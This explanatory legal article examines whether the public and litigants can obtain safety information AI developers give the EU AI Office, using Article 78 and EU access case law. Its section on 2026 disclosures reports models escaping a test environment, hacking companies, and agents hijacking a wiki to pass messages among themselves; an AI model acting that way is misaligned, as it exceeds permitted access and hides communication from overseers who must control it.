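# Can the public and litigants obtain what AI developers tell safety regulators?

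## What do AI developers tell regulators, and who else may want to read it?

Companies that build advanced AI models give public authorities unpublished information about their models: test results, assessments of how a model could cause harm, descriptions of the company's security, and incident reports. European Union law has required companies to provide some of this information since August 2025, and since August 2026 the regulator has been able to demand it and punish refusals.

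Other people may want to read the same material, and there are two legal ways they might get it. Anyone can make an access request, which asks a public body for a document it holds, without giving a reason. A person who sues a developer can also ask the court for disclosure of evidence, an order that makes the developer give relevant documents to its opponent. Regulators depend on candor, which here means that developers tell them about known or suspected hazards fully and early, beyond the minimum the law requires. A company that expects its words to appear in a newspaper or a courtroom has a reason to tell regulators less.

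### The AI Office and the models it supervises

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the companies that provide these models. In June 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people at the end of July.

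The EU's rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Until 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office could only engage informally with companies, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" during that year. The Office can now demand documents, require access to a model and interview staff, and the Commission can fine a company or bar its model from the EU market. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

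The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models it singles out for their capabilities or reach. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the dangers: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations).

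The Act briefly states that these providers must assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show by other means that they comply with the Act. A company that hasn't signed therefore has the same duties under the Act but doesn't have to produce the documents the Code requires. The most relevant part of the Code here is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to systemic-risk models. Its chairs drafted it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and warned that the arithmetic threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

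### What reaches the regulator

| Disclosure | When the AI Office gets it | Compulsory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Only when the Office asks | Compulsory, with an exception for some open-source models |
| Safety framework | Within five business days after the company confirms it | Voluntary in form: a signatory's way of meeting Article 55 |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | Voluntary in form, as above |
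| Serious incident report | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Compulsory under Article 55; the day counts come from the Code |
| Answer to an information request (Article 91) | By the date the Office sets | Compulsory |
| Briefings, meetings, offers of access to a model | When the company chooses | Voluntary |

Technical documentation is the basic record of how a company built a model and what the model can do. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the Code, requires the Office to give the legal basis and purpose of each request and to ask only for the items it strictly needs. The company keeps every superseded version for ten years after the model's release, so it can hold a file for a decade without any official having seen it.

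A safety framework sets out how a company manages risk across all its models. It defines tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards each tier requires. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories give the Office the unredacted text.

The Model Report is the most detailed of these documents. A signatory uses it to tell the AI Office how it assessed and reduced the risks of one model. The signatory must justify its decision to release the model and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all test results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and, in outline, how it plans to develop the model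 over the next six months. It may redact information only on the basis of national security law. For its most capable models, the signatory updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and attaches a log of what changed and why. The public gets much less, because signatories promise to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary".

A company must report a serious incident within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. The first report can give little detail. The company's analysis of the root cause, including any failure of its own safeguards, may follow later but must be complete within 60 days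 after the incident is over. Signatories to the Code "recognise" that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not bind courts.

Nearly all of this relies on developers' own statements. In a November 2026 open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and said the EU should build the capacity to check them (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

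### The disclosures of 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI developers were still sharing information with regulators voluntarily. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission but had not offered access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model, after the EU had sought access for months.

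In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The next day, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", Foo reported for Reuters. The Office did not yet have the power to make either company report the incidents.

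On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (the lawyer Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer, even if it has broken no other rule.

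In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another there in roughly 18,000 posts. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay". It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to meet. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines plainly applied.

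dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents on the summer's intrusions, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews account relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said more generally that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Uuk notes that the Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

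As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission has not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect an investigation into each company in December or January, and that the Commission confirms only that it is assessing their replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two intrusions, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, much of what the two companies told the Commission in July was voluntary, and a company that regrets disclosing it can decline to share such information again.

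### A sample report

An invented example will keep the legal questions concrete. Suppose that a developer has signed the Code and is about to release a chat assistant built on its own systemic-risk model. Its Model Report (the sample report, from here on) contains four passages of interest:

1. The test figures: the assistant encouraged self-harm in 3 of 1,000 test conversations with distressed users.
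2. The security of the model's weights: how the developer guards the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run.
3. A frank view of the cause: the developer's engineers think that they trained the assistant to be too agreeable, so that it sometimes goes along with a user's despair.
4. The planned fix: a round of retraining that will reach users with the next version.

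The developer releases the assistant. Some months later a user in distress talks to it, it encourages self-harm, and the user suffers a serious injury.

Three of the passages contain test results, security measures and planned safeguards, which the Code clearly requires. It is less clear that the Code requires the third passage, the frank view of the cause. The Code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident, but before release it requires only test results and "any information relevant to understanding them", which a cautious lawyer could read narrowly. The same lawyer might question whether three bad conversations belong in a Model Report, since the Commission does not list self-harm among the dangers it names. A nervous developer would therefore be most likely to leave out the third passage, although the AI Office would probably learn the most from it.

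After the injury, the developer must send a second document, a serious incident report, within fifteen days of learning that its assistant was involved. The root cause analysis it must then provide will cover much of the same material as the third passage.

### Two copies and their readers

The AI Office and the developer each hold a copy of the sample report, and different laws govern access to each copy. An access request goes to a public body, so it can obtain only the AI Office's copy. A claimant who wants evidence from the developer asks a court to order the developer to produce it, and what the Commission would have released to a journalist does not determine what the court will order.

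The developer and the regulator also hold different documents alongside their copies. The developer has the drafts, the emails in which engineers argued about the cause, and the full record of the 1,000 conversations. The Code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The regulator has officials' notes and follow-up questions, and is bound by the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the Act. The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office, may also see parts of the regulator's copy. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

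Sometimes the regulator has no copy to request. The AI Office receives technical documentation only if it asks for it, and the only record of a telephone briefing is what an official wrote down. A developer worried about access requests can considerably limit what others can obtain by talking instead of writing, but this also leaves the AI Office with less information to use.

Different readers might want different parts of the sample report. Journalists and campaigners would want the test figures and the date the AI Office learned of them, because they are checking on the regulator as much as on the company. They have some reason to check, since outside researchers found the hijacked wiki. A competitor would have less use for the figures than for the planned fix, or for the sections of a real Model Report that describe new training techniques and more efficient designs. The security passage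 would be most useful to a thief. An access request needs no reason, so a competitor can file one as easily as a journalist can.

The injured user needs the figures and the developer's frank view of the cause, which together show that the developer knew of the danger before release and had an idea where it came from. Investors might want the same two passages to find out whether the company told its shareholders one thing and the AI Office another. Some claimants will be abroad, especially in the United States, where lawyers call disclosure of evidence discovery. An American user who suffered the same injury from the same assistant would have good reason to ask for what the developer wrote to the AI Office.

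## What does the AI Act's duty of confidentiality cover?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep its copy of the sample report confidential, but does not apply to the developer's copy. The article binds the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities that police AI products, and the notified bodies that check some AI systems before they go on sale. It also binds anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act, such as the outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. All of them must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work.

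Article 78 lists interests that the duty must protect "in particular", which leaves room for others:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code
- the Act's enforcement, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The duty covers information a developer volunteers as well as information the law requires it to provide, so it applies to both a telephone briefing and a Model Report.

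Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so it doesn't make a document secret by itself. Other laws, including the law on access requests with its own exceptions, determine what is confidential and how strongly it is protected.

The duty also allows several kinds of disclosure. Authorities can issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell the public that an assistant sometimes encourages self-harm without releasing any of the report. Developers must still give information to prosecutors where national criminal law requires it. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it, so the developer may still have a copy after the regulator has deleted its own.

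### Why a court can still order the developer to produce its copy

Article 78 restricts people who obtain information while applying the Act. The developer wrote the sample report, and the article doesn't give it a right to withhold its own documents from a judge. The list of protected interests includes criminal and administrative proceedings but not civil ones. If the injured user sues, the developer therefore can't refuse to produce the report on the ground that the AI Office must keep the same text confidential. The developer can ask the judge to limit who reads the report's trade secrets, but that protection comes from the rules on court proceedings.

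### The exception for revealing wrongdoing

Article 78 protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. The directive lets companies sue people who steal or leak their secrets. Its *Article 5 Exceptions* list the cases in which courts must dismiss such a claim, including when someone exercises free expression or reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also lists an exception for disclosure that protects a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law.

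It is unclear what effect this defence to a lawsuit has in a rule for officials. On a generous reading, an AI Office employee could tell a newspaper that a developer had hidden a danger. But the exception appears only in the line on intellectual property and business information, so the employee would still have to keep information confidential to protect investigations and security. According to its recitals (the explanatory preamble), the directive also does not release public authorities from their own duties of confidentiality. The exception might therefore help someone who has already disclosed a secret, but it doesn't give a journalist or a claimant a right to demand one.

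### What changes when the Commission opens proceedings

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets more detailed rules that apply once the Commission starts proceedings that could end in a fine.

Article 8 of the regulation gives the company under investigation access to the file, so that it can answer the evidence against it. The right begins when the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the other documents in the file without redactions, but must promise not to show them to their client. The right does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers.

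This could expose the sample report to a competitor's lawyers. Suppose the AI Office investigates a rival developer and puts the sample report in the file for comparison. The rival's outside lawyers might then read how the developer guards its model's weights, although the rival's engineers could not. The lawyers could use the document only in that investigation or in related proceedings about the AI Act, not in a product liability case. This restriction applies to documents that a company obtains from the file and does not stop a court from ordering a developer to produce documents it already had.

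The injured user gains nothing from Article 8, because only the company that receives the preliminary findings has access to the file.

Article 9 puts most of the burden of keeping a document confidential on whoever supplied it. The Commission can set a deadline for the supplier to mark the confidential passages, justify each claim of confidentiality, and provide a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If the supplier fails to do this, the Commission "may" treat the information as not confidential, so a missed deadline doesn't automatically waive the claim.

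Even a well-justified claim can fail, because the Commission may decide that the information isn't confidential or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then tell the supplier, who has a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can release the information only after giving a reasoned decision and waiting at least another week.

### What protects a report sent earlier

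Article 9 forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets in documents obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation. A Model Report usually arrives long before any such proceedings. The Commission can also request information before it opens a case, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. As worded, the ban therefore doesn't cover what those two companies have told the Commission so far about the summer's intrusions. If the Commission later adds an earlier document to a case file, the rules on marking and justifying confidential passages probably apply, because they refer to documents "in its file" and don't specify when the Commission must have received them.

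Until then, earlier documents are protected by the general duties in Article 78 and in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 339 forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by "professional secrecy", even after they leave their jobs. The implementing regulation extends this duty to the experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models. Both articles cover voluntary briefings.

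A developer that briefs the AI Office early therefore has some protection, but fewer procedural rules to rely on. Neither Article 78 nor Article 339 sets out how to mark a passage as confidential or how much notice the developer gets before it is released. A cautious developer would mark its documents without waiting for the Commission to ask.

### Is a known hazard a secret at all?

A trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Söderlund, 2025, *High-risk AI transparency?*).

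Knowledge of a defect is a poor fit for the requirement of commercial value. A training method is valuable to a developer because its rivals don't have it. Knowing that an assistant encouraged self-harm in 3 of 1,000 test conversations gives the developer no such advantage. Keeping that result secret is valuable only because customers and claimants would react to it. The directive's recitals support both sides. Under them, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests", which could include almost any embarrassing fact. But they also require a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential.

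Information that isn't a trade secret can still come under professional secrecy. The EU courts decide whether it does with a test from *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006). The Commission had fined Austrian banks in the "Lombard Club" case for breaking competition law, and Bank Austria tried to stop it from publishing even a redacted version of the decision. In 2003, the president of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) had found no urgent reason to delay publication.

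The General Court's *Akzo Nobel and Others v Commission* (2015) restates the test. Professional secrecy protects information only if all of these conditions hold:

- Only a limited number of people know it.
- Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to someone else.
- The interests that disclosure would harm objectively deserve protection.

The court decides whether an interest deserves protection by weighing it against the public interest in open institutions. For a known hazard, most of the argument will be about this condition, because few people outside the developer and the AI Office will have read the sample report, and its release could clearly cost the developer money.

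### Can a company ask for secrecy because it fears being sued?

The courts have answered this question in cases about cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete. A cartel member that confesses to the Commission can escape some or all of its fine under an arrangement called leniency. Its confession can then help customers who overpaid claim compensation.

Evonik Degussa, a chemical company, confessed in 2002 to its part in a cartel for hydrogen peroxide and a related chemical, and paid no fine. The Commission published a short version of its decision in 2007 and proposed a fuller one in 2011. Evonik Degussa and another cartel member, Akzo Nobel, objected to the release of details they had volunteered.

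In Akzo Nobel's case, the General Court accepted that publication would cause serious harm by making it easier for customers to prove their claims in a German court. It still ruled against Akzo Nobel, holding that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details from the public. People harmed by the cartel are entitled to learn those details and use them to claim compensation, and the company can challenge the Commission's decision in court if it thinks the decision is wrong.

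Akzo Nobel also argued that publication would discourage other companies from confessing. The court agreed that giving leniency documents to claimants could have this effect, but held that only the Commission could weigh the danger to its leniency programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017) that a company has no interest of its own in the programme's effectiveness. By the same reasoning, a developer could not stop the release of its report by arguing that other developers would become less candid. The AI Office itself would have to accept that the danger was real and act on it.

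In the same case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission may never publish word-for-word quotations from a leniency statement, which is a company's confession, but may quote the supporting documents after removing business secrets and other confidential information. The developer's frank view of the cause resembles a confession. However, the Commission had promised in its leniency notice not to disclose confessions, and neither Article 78 nor the implementing regulation contains a similar promise.

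The court agreed with Evonik Degussa on one point. It held that the independent hearing officer, who rules on confidentiality disputes in competition cases, should have considered whether the Commission had led the company to expect secrecy. A developer that obtained a written promise of confidentiality before a voluntary briefing could make the same argument. The AI regulation copies the competition rules on release almost word for word, but it mentions no hearing officer and leaves the decision to the Commission.

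A company that has not been able to defend itself in court gets more protection. The Commission dropped its case against Pergan, a German chemical company, because the alleged conduct was too old to punish. But its decision against other companies still described Pergan's involvement, and Pergan could not challenge that description in court. The Court of First Instance (2007) ruled that the passages about Pergan were confidential because the company was entitled to the presumption of innocence. It added that confidentiality could not depend on how useful the passages might be as evidence in national courts. By then the Commission had already put the passages online, since Pergan had not asked for an emergency order to stop it.

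The European Court of Justice (2018) ruled that national financial supervisors may have to disclose information protected by professional secrecy for use in civil or commercial proceedings, with the authorities and courts weighing the interests on each side. In *Baumeister*, another 2018 judgment on financial supervision, it ruled that not everything in a supervisor's file is automatically confidential.

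### The sample report, passage by passage

Applying these tests to an AI developer's report involves some guesswork, because the precedents come mainly from competition law. These are the likely results while the Commission has not found any breach of the AI Act:

| Passage | Trade secret? | Covered by professional secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Test figures | Doubtful, because rivals would gain little from them | Uncertain |
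| Security of the weights | Yes | Yes, because a thief could use the details |
| Frank view of the cause | Only for details of the training method | Yes for those details, uncertain for the rest |
| Planned fix | Yes, if the method is new and rivals don't know it | Yes, but less so as it ages |

It's unclear whether the duty covers the figures and the frank view of the cause, because the sample report doesn't closely match either the cartel cases or Pergan's. Nobody has found that the developer broke the law, so the court's reasons for exposing a fined company don't fully apply. Pergan's argument doesn't fit well either, because Pergan disputed what the Commission accused it of, whereas the developer wrote these figures itself.

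The better argument is that the bare figures don't deserve secrecy once the assistant is on sale, because people who use it have a strong interest in knowing that it can encourage self-harm. The developer's wish to avoid legal claims from those people is a poor reason to keep this from them. The developer has a fairer objection if readers would misunderstand the figures, for example because the test used unusually difficult conversations, but the AI Office could publish an explanation alongside them. Until a court rules, officials may well find it safer to withhold the figures and issue a warning.

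If the Commission fined the developer for failing to deal with this hazard, the cartel cases would apply much more directly. The Commission could describe the hazard in its published decision, and the developer could not object merely because the injured user would read it. But the courts treat publishing a decision differently from releasing the documents behind it, so the user might not see the sample report.

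Claims to secrecy also weaken over time. The Court of Justice of the European Union presumes that business information more than five years old is no longer confidential, unless the company shows that the information is still essential to its commercial position. A planned fix for an AI model could lose its commercial value much sooner, but a weakness in the security of the weights might remain dangerous for as long as the developer uses the same system.

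### Do trade secrets keep regulators from seeing enough?

Some critics worry about the opposite, that developers will use confidentiality to withhold information from the regulator. In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (July 2025), Gauci, who runs a Maltese law firm, argued that Article 78 lets companies delay or refuse disclosure by claiming that information is a trade secret, while authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary". Gauci proposed requiring companies to prove that disclosure would cause a specific harm, and creating secure facilities where officials could examine sensitive systems.

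Gauci is right that a reluctant developer could dispute what is "strictly necessary". But Article 78 doesn't let a company withhold material just by calling it a trade secret, and the phrase about not hindering enforcement that the essay attributes to the article isn't in it. Gauci also relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment about credit scoring, for a principle that would help the AI Office: an authority or a court, not the company, decides whether a claim to secrecy succeeds.

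Söderlund reads the Act more favorably. Writing mainly about AI systems used in high-risk settings, she argues that it gives oversight bodies broad access because they must keep what they see confidential. She worries more that companies carry out many of the required assessments themselves, that national authorities have too much to supervise, and that experts may not understand a complex system even with full access to it.

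For general-purpose models, the implementing regulation has since addressed much of Gauci's criticism. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer can dispute how much the Commission needs.

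These powers work best when officials already know what to look for. Evaluators with access to the weights could repeat the 1,000 test conversations, but the weights would not show that the developer's engineers blamed the assistant's agreeableness. Evaluators would have to find that explanation in the developer's internal documents, or the developer would have to volunteer it.

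## Can a member of the public get the documents from the Commission?

Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for the sample report, and the Commission would probably have to release some of it if it examined the report on its own merits. The right to ask comes from the EU's access regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which covers every document the Commission holds, including those that companies send to the AI Office.

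### Making a request

The right belongs to EU citizens and to people and companies based in an EU country. The Commission may also give documents to people elsewhere, but doesn't have to. An American user could have someone in the EU file the request, since applicants don't have to give a reason. The request must be in writing and precise enough for officials to identify the document. If the description is too vague, officials must help the applicant clarify it.

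The Commission has 15 working days to release the document or explain its refusal. It can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents. If a company wrote the document and it isn't already clear whether an exception applies, the Commission must ask the company, but the company cannot veto the release.

If an exception covers only some passages, the Commission must release the rest. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026), it released 28.5% of requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and withheld 22.8%. These figures are weak evidence of how often it releases company documents, because more than half of the exceptions officials cited concerned personal data, and many of the partial releases may have left out only a few names.

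The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that the Commission applies the regulation only to documents it has registered, a practice the Ombudsman has repeatedly called problematic. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it didn't have them. An official's unregistered note of a developer's telephone briefing could still be hard to obtain.

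### If the Commission refuses

An applicant who gets nothing, or only part of a document, has 15 working days to ask the Commission to reconsider. The Commission's Secretariat-General, not the department that refused, then reviews the decision under the same time limits. In 2025, the review led to more access for about two-thirds of the documents. If the Commission doesn't answer in time, that counts as a refusal.

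The applicant can then complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Commission release a document but can't order it to. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reports that the Commission ignored a recommendation to consider releasing a risk report by the social media platform X.

The General Court can annul a refusal, and its judges can read the disputed document to check whether the Commission described it accurately. But they don't publish the document. After an annulment, the Commission has to make a new decision that follows the judgment, and the applicant may have waited years by then.

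### How a developer can stop a release

A developer can also ask the General Court to annul a decision to release its documents. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this for decisions that directly and individually concern the company. The company has two months to file, but filing doesn't delay the release. To prevent the release in the meantime, it must also ask the court's president for an emergency order, and show that it has an arguable case and that publication would cause serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Rules that the Commission adopted in 2001 gave companies ten working days' warning before a release they opposed, so that they had time to go to court.

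PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, used this procedure against the European Medicines Agency. In 2016 it won an order that stopped the agency from releasing a clinical study report. It lost the main case in 2018 and its appeal in 2020, because it had not explained concretely how the release would harm it. But the litigation kept the report secret for about four years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

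Judges grant such orders because nobody can undo a publication. For the same reason, in February 2025 the Court of Justice granted the Commission's request to suspend part of a judgment about vaccine contracts until it had decided the appeal.

### The exceptions

| Exception | AI documents it might cover | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | Details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon | No |
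| Personal data | Engineers' names, an injured user's medical details | No, but an applicant can show a specific public-interest need for the data |
| Commercial interests | Training methods, product plans | Yes |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | Written arguments to a court, lawyers' advice | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Answers to the AI Office during an inquiry | Yes |
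| Unfinished decisions | Material on whether to act against a developer | Yes |

It isn't enough for a document to concern one of these subjects. The Commission normally has to explain how its release would specifically and actually harm the protected interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. For unfinished decisions the harm must also be serious. (For some classes of documents the Commission can presume the harm without examining each one.)

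*Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024) applied this test to the Commission's contracts for COVID-19 vaccines. The EU General Court ruled that the Commission had not shown how wider access to the clauses on compensation for defective vaccines would harm the manufacturers. The Commission appealed, so the ruling may not be final. One of the Court of Justice's independent advisers gave his opinion on the appeal in June 2026 (Rantos (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*).

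**Public security.** The courts give institutions the most freedom here. A judgment in the civil-liberties group Statewatch's collection of cases leaves them a "wide discretion" to decide whether a release could endanger the public. Sea-Watch, a charity that rescues migrants at sea, asked the EU's border agency, Frontex, for records of an aerial operation. Frontex refused access to 73 documents, mainly for reasons of public security, and the General Court largely sided with the agency (Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access*).

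The exception for **commercial interests** protects things like business strategy, customer relationships, working methods and expertise, but not everything about a company. As with professional secrecy, a fear of being sued isn't enough. In 2011 the General Court ruled that a cartel member's wish to avoid compensation claims was not a commercial interest. Technical data about a product has a better claim to protection. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* describes a case in which the court let the medicines agency withhold such data about BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, although an appeal is pending.

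**Investigations.** In *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court of Justice defined an investigation as a structured and formal procedure for collecting and analyzing information so that an institution can take a position. That definition could cover the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic even though the Commission hasn't opened a formal case. A Model Report submitted routinely before a model's release fits it less well. The exception protects the purpose of an investigation, so the Commission must explain how a particular disclosure would interfere with that purpose.

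The exception for court proceedings mainly protects legal advice and documents written for a court case. The developer wrote the sample report for a regulator, so the exception should not cover it merely because a user might one day sue.

The AI Office could use the exception for **unfinished decisions** while it decides whether to act on the sample report. The regulation also protects officials' internal opinions after a decision, but this would not cover the frank view of the cause given by the developer's engineers, because they are not officials.

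Each exception lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it. The usual limit is 30 years, but commercial interests can justify a longer period.

Some exceptions can be overridden by a public interest in disclosure, but the applicant must prove that interest using the facts of the case. A general appeal to transparency isn't enough, and few applicants succeed. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024) summarizes a case that the applicants won, which concerned technical standards that form part of EU law. The court held that people must be able to read the law that binds them, an argument that doesn't apply to a Model Report.

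### Why a claimant's need for evidence rarely counts

When the Commission releases a document to one person, it in effect releases it to everyone. It can't release the sample report on the condition that only the injured user reads it, and it can't treat that user better than a competitor or a thief, because it has no right to ask who wants the document or why. It must therefore consider what would happen if anyone could read the report.

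The user's wish for evidence usually counts as a private interest. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a man whom the EU had placed on a terrorism sanctions list asked for the documents behind that decision. The Court of Justice ruled that the access regulation serves the general public and does not protect one person's particular interest in a document, however strong it is. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a cartel case, the court said that a claimant might still succeed by showing that a particular document is necessary to the claim. That will be difficult for someone who can ask a judge to order the developer to produce its own copy.

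### Breyer v REA: documents about an AI lie detector

The closest precedent on access to an AI developer's documents concerns iBorderCtrl, an EU research project on border checks. The project tested, among other things, software that was supposed to detect lies from tiny movements in travelers' faces, according to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary. A group of companies and universities ran iBorderCtrl and sent its reports to the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which funded the project.

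In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist, asked for the documents on the project's approval and development. He listed 15 development documents. One was already public, and the REA released three in part and refused the other eleven. It overlooked the approval documents altogether. Breyer sued, and the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) gave him a partial victory. After reading the unredacted documents, the judges sorted their contents roughly as follows:

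| The REA could not withhold as commercial | The REA could withhold |
|---|---|
| Summaries of border policy and of the relevant law | How the project applied the law to its own technology |
| Descriptions of border procedures and of technology already on the market | The design of the system and the reasons for choosing particular technology |
| Plans for promoting the project to the general public | Plans for approaching business partners |
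| The ethics adviser's appointment, without personal data | Quality-control methods and progress reports |

Breyer won mostly general background, much of it from public sources. The REA had argued that compiling it took intellectual work, but the court wanted evidence that the compilation added something new and valuable. Technical language didn't make a passage commercially sensitive either.

The court was much more protective of the project's analysis of its own risks. One document discussed false positives and false negatives in the software, the danger of stigmatizing people, and the planned safeguards. The judges accepted that this analysis could stay secret because it revealed the group's expertise and methods. The ruling is a bad sign for anyone who wants a Model Report, which consists largely of the same kind of analysis.

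Two of the REA's other arguments failed. It said that the ethical assessments could damage the participants' reputations, but it didn't explain how, and the court added that such a system was already known to raise ethical and legal concerns. The REA also feared that researchers would stop joining EU projects if their confidential documents might become public. The court found this fear unfounded because a careful examination of each request protects researchers' legitimate interests. That answer was a legal one, and the court cited no evidence about how researchers behave.

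Breyer also argued that the public had an overriding interest in a publicly funded technology that might threaten fundamental rights. The court agreed that people should be able to debate such technology, but thought they could do so using the results the project had to publish. It stressed that iBorderCtrl was only research. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, nonetheless presented the judgment as a win for transparency in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*.

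The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023 but corrected part of the reasoning, as De Bandt explains. A legal duty to respect fundamental rights doesn't prove that anyone has obeyed it, so there can still be a public interest in checking. Officials' access to information also can't replace public access. The Commission therefore could not refuse to release the sample report merely because the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks and the AI Office has read the report.

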